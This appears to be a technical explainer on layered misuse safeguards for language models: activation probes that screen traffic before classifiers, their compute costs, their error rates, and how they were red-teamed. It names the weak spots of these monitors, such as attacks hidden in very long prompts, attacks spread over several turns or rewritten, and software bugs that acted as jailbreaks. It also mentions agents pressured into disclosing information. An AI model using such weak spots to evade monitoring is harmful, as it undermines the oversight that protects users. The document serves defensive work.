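False alarms by the probe use extra computation but don't affect users unless the classifier also flags the exchange. At 5% escalation, 49,100 of the 50,000 escalated exchanges are harmless. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, the service refuses 491 harmless exchanges, about 0.05% of all traffic. Human review is practical only after this stage. At two minutes each, a person would need nearly 1,700 hours to review all 50,000 escalated exchanges, but about 45 hours to review the 1,346 that the classifier flags.

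The 85.5% also depends on how much the two stages' misses overlap. The system catches an exchange only if both stages flag it, so it misses fewer harmful exchanges when both stages miss the same ones. Suppose the probe misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the classifier would miss only 50 if it ran on all of them. If those 50 are among the probe's 100, the system catches 900 instead of 855.

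### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's January 2026 system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous generation judged prompts and replies separately, so it missed harm that was visible only when the two were read together. Anthropic first replaced it with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. This made the system harder to break but required 50% more computation.

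They then put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the exchange classifier. It escalated about 10% of traffic. The compute formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share the paper reports. Screening therefore used most of the remaining compute, and using a probe for that stage nearly eliminates the compute it needs.

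A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation for each token. The paper gives Gemma 3 27B as an example, with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all layers takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The developers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. This means scoring all the conversations and placing the threshold just below the scores of the top one in 1,000. Using the same refusal rate makes the comparison fairer, because a classifier could otherwise look more robust just by refusing more.

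At that setting, the all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. It did better than the small screening classifier and nearly as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so a strong score from one could make up for a weak score from the other. The Haiku classifier scores only escalated exchanges, so averaging can help only with those.

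In the final system, the probe scores each exchange using Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and escalates those above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. During a month of real traffic, when the system did not act on its decisions, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%.

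The developers also paid outsiders to attack each system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
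| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

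The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker. If it were as easy to break as the version with two classifiers, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and they would reveal one or none about half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. The developers also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between campaigns. The safer conclusion is that the probe greatly reduced the computation the system needs without making it noticeably easier to break.

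The improvement in refusals also depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05%. But the previous generation in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the version with two classifiers refused less than the final system.

### Long prompts and other unfamiliar traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack. It then tested on prompts that differed from the training data. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe DeepMind selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the input.

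| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
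| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If 20 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, they barely change the average. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest, so text outside that stretch can't lower the score. It was trained only on short prompts and still caught 97% of attacks in long ones. Another design reached a similar overall error when trained on long prompts, but that training took 22 times the resources.

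One of the paper's captions describes the probes as better than language models at over 10,000 times lower cost. The cost difference is real, but the paper's description of the two as "comparable" elsewhere is more accurate. Flash has a lower weighted error than the probes in the main results, and it misses about half as many of the rewritten and multi-turn attacks.

Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The Gemini system uses two thresholds to pass prompts with very low scores, flag those with very high scores, and send only the uncertain ones to Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The paper gives both 8% and about 3% as the share of prompts sent to Flash, and the cost fits the smaller figure better. Past the best point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error, because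 the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences. A patient's request for medical advice counts as high-stakes although it isn't an attack, so these labels are less closely related to attack success than harm labels are. The probes used Llama 3.3 70B's activations and were trained on conversations generated by GPT-4o. On six other datasets, including medical notes and real chats, their average AUROC was above 0.91, and they needed about a millionth of the computation of a language model classifier.

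With the threshold set strictly enough to allow only 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should make decisions that affect users on its own, but that a probe with a looser threshold can work as a first filter. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it considerably, so labelling a small number before deployment is worthwhile.

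Their rule for escalation needs changing before use, though. They sent the conversations with scores closest to the median to the language model. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, those near the median are ordinary, and the same rule would escalate them while leaving the highest-scoring ones unchecked.

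### Whether the misses are the attacks that work

A harm detector could catch most attacks and still miss the most dangerous ones. If a company's probe scored successful attacks lower than failed ones, as Luo and colleagues' harm score did, it would be more likely to miss the attacks that the model also fails to refuse. The catch rate on successful attacks therefore needs to be measured separately.

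*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. Its probe monitors Reflection AI's Beam model, scoring every token and using separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's assistance. The developers labelled individual stretches of each conversation, so a harmless reply to a harmful request counts as harmless. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful stretches in the test data, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data.

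They then replayed attacks that had already beaten Beam's safeguards. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, so the probe caught about 93% of the successes. It caught harmful material in general at almost the same rate, so there is no sign that its misses were concentrated among working attacks. The probe had an advantage over a score based only on the prompt because it could also read the model's reply, although most flags came before the answer began. Of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, 16 still had at least one unflagged success.

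Attackers can adapt to any fixed score, so results on recorded attacks probably overstate how well it will work once attackers encounter it.

The same study shows that a probe that needs few operations can still noticeably reduce output per GPU. Running the probe on the four GPUs that served Beam reduced output by 4.8% with 64 users. Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the system now used five GPUs. Sharing was therefore more efficient unless the fifth GPU had spare capacity for other work.

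A defender can sometimes predict that an attack will succeed shortly before it does. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether a probe can detect when an AI agent under pressure is about to disclose information it has access to. The signal was strongest just after the agent had read the information and weakened with distance from the disclosure, so the probe couldn't identify risky conversations early. It also flagged disclosures that the agent's rules allowed. A lightweight text classifier trained on labelled actions recovered most of the signal, which suggests trying one before building a probe.

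That paper recommends a lenient threshold for sending an action to a reviewer and a strict one for stopping the agent. The reviewer should have information that the first check lacked, such as the drafted reply, because checking the same input again adds little.

### Which reported attacks to reproduce first

Companies also receive reports of jailbreaks from users and researchers, and somebody has to reproduce them before fixing anything. One reasonable way to order the reports is by

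priority = chance that the attack works × severity if it does ÷ time needed to test it.

Suppose two reports take equally long to test. One has a 60% chance of working and a severity of 1, because it would only make the model swear. The other has a 10% chance of working and a severity of 20, because it would make the model help with malware. Multiplying chance by severity gives priorities of 0.6 and 2, so the malware report comes first, whereas sorting by predicted success alone would put it second.

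Severity is hard to score consistently. Anthropic, which notes that the industry has no agreed way to describe it, proposed a framework on 30 June 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with existing schemes for software flaws. Two of those schemes correspond to separate terms in the formula. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says developers often grade reports by rubrics that outsiders can't see, and proposes publishing them.

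An attack's severity depends partly on how many dangerous questions it can get the model to answer and how good the answers are. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, one attack method cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of advanced science from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. An attack that gets past every safeguard but weakens the model this much is less urgent than one that gets past them without such a large loss of capability.

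Predicting whether a reported attack will succeed is more useful when hundreds of reports arrive at once or each test takes a specialist's time. A team that can reproduce an attack with a few queries should test it instead, because probes and similarity scores are least reliable on unfamiliar methods, and reports of those may be the most valuable. Grouping near-identical reports by their embeddings can also save work, although the same technique worded differently by another writer will probably end up in a different group.

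### Sampling the traffic below the threshold

As in red teaming, checking a random sample of the exchanges that the probe did not escalate can reveal what it missed. But harmful exchanges are so rare in ordinary traffic that a small sample is nearly useless. In the example with one million exchanges, the probe missed 100 among the 950,000 it did not escalate, or one in 9,500. A sample of 3,217 would have about a 71% chance of containing none of them. That sample size comes from Alfano and colleagues, who calculated that finding no flags in 3,217 harmless sessions is compatible with a true flag rate of up to 0.12%. By the same calculation, if a sample of that size contained no missed cases, there could still be up to 1,140 among the 950,000 exchanges, which is more than all the harmful exchanges in the example.

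Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes it easier to estimate how many exchanges the probe misses. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed exchanges are among the 100,000 with the next-highest scores. A random 10,000 of those would contain about eight, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 80. Another 10,000 from the remaining 850,000 would probably contain none of the other 20, but could reveal a large failure, such as a whole type of prompt that the probe misses. Running the full classifier on both samples would raise the system's cost from 5.1% to 7.1% of the original. People would still need to read some of the exchanges to find those that the classifier itself misses.

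The sample can also reveal faults outside the probe. Anthropic's developers found that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and testing the classifier alone would not detect such bugs. If reviewers also record whether the model complied with each harmful request, the company gets the labels it would need to train a predictor of attack success for the current version of the model.
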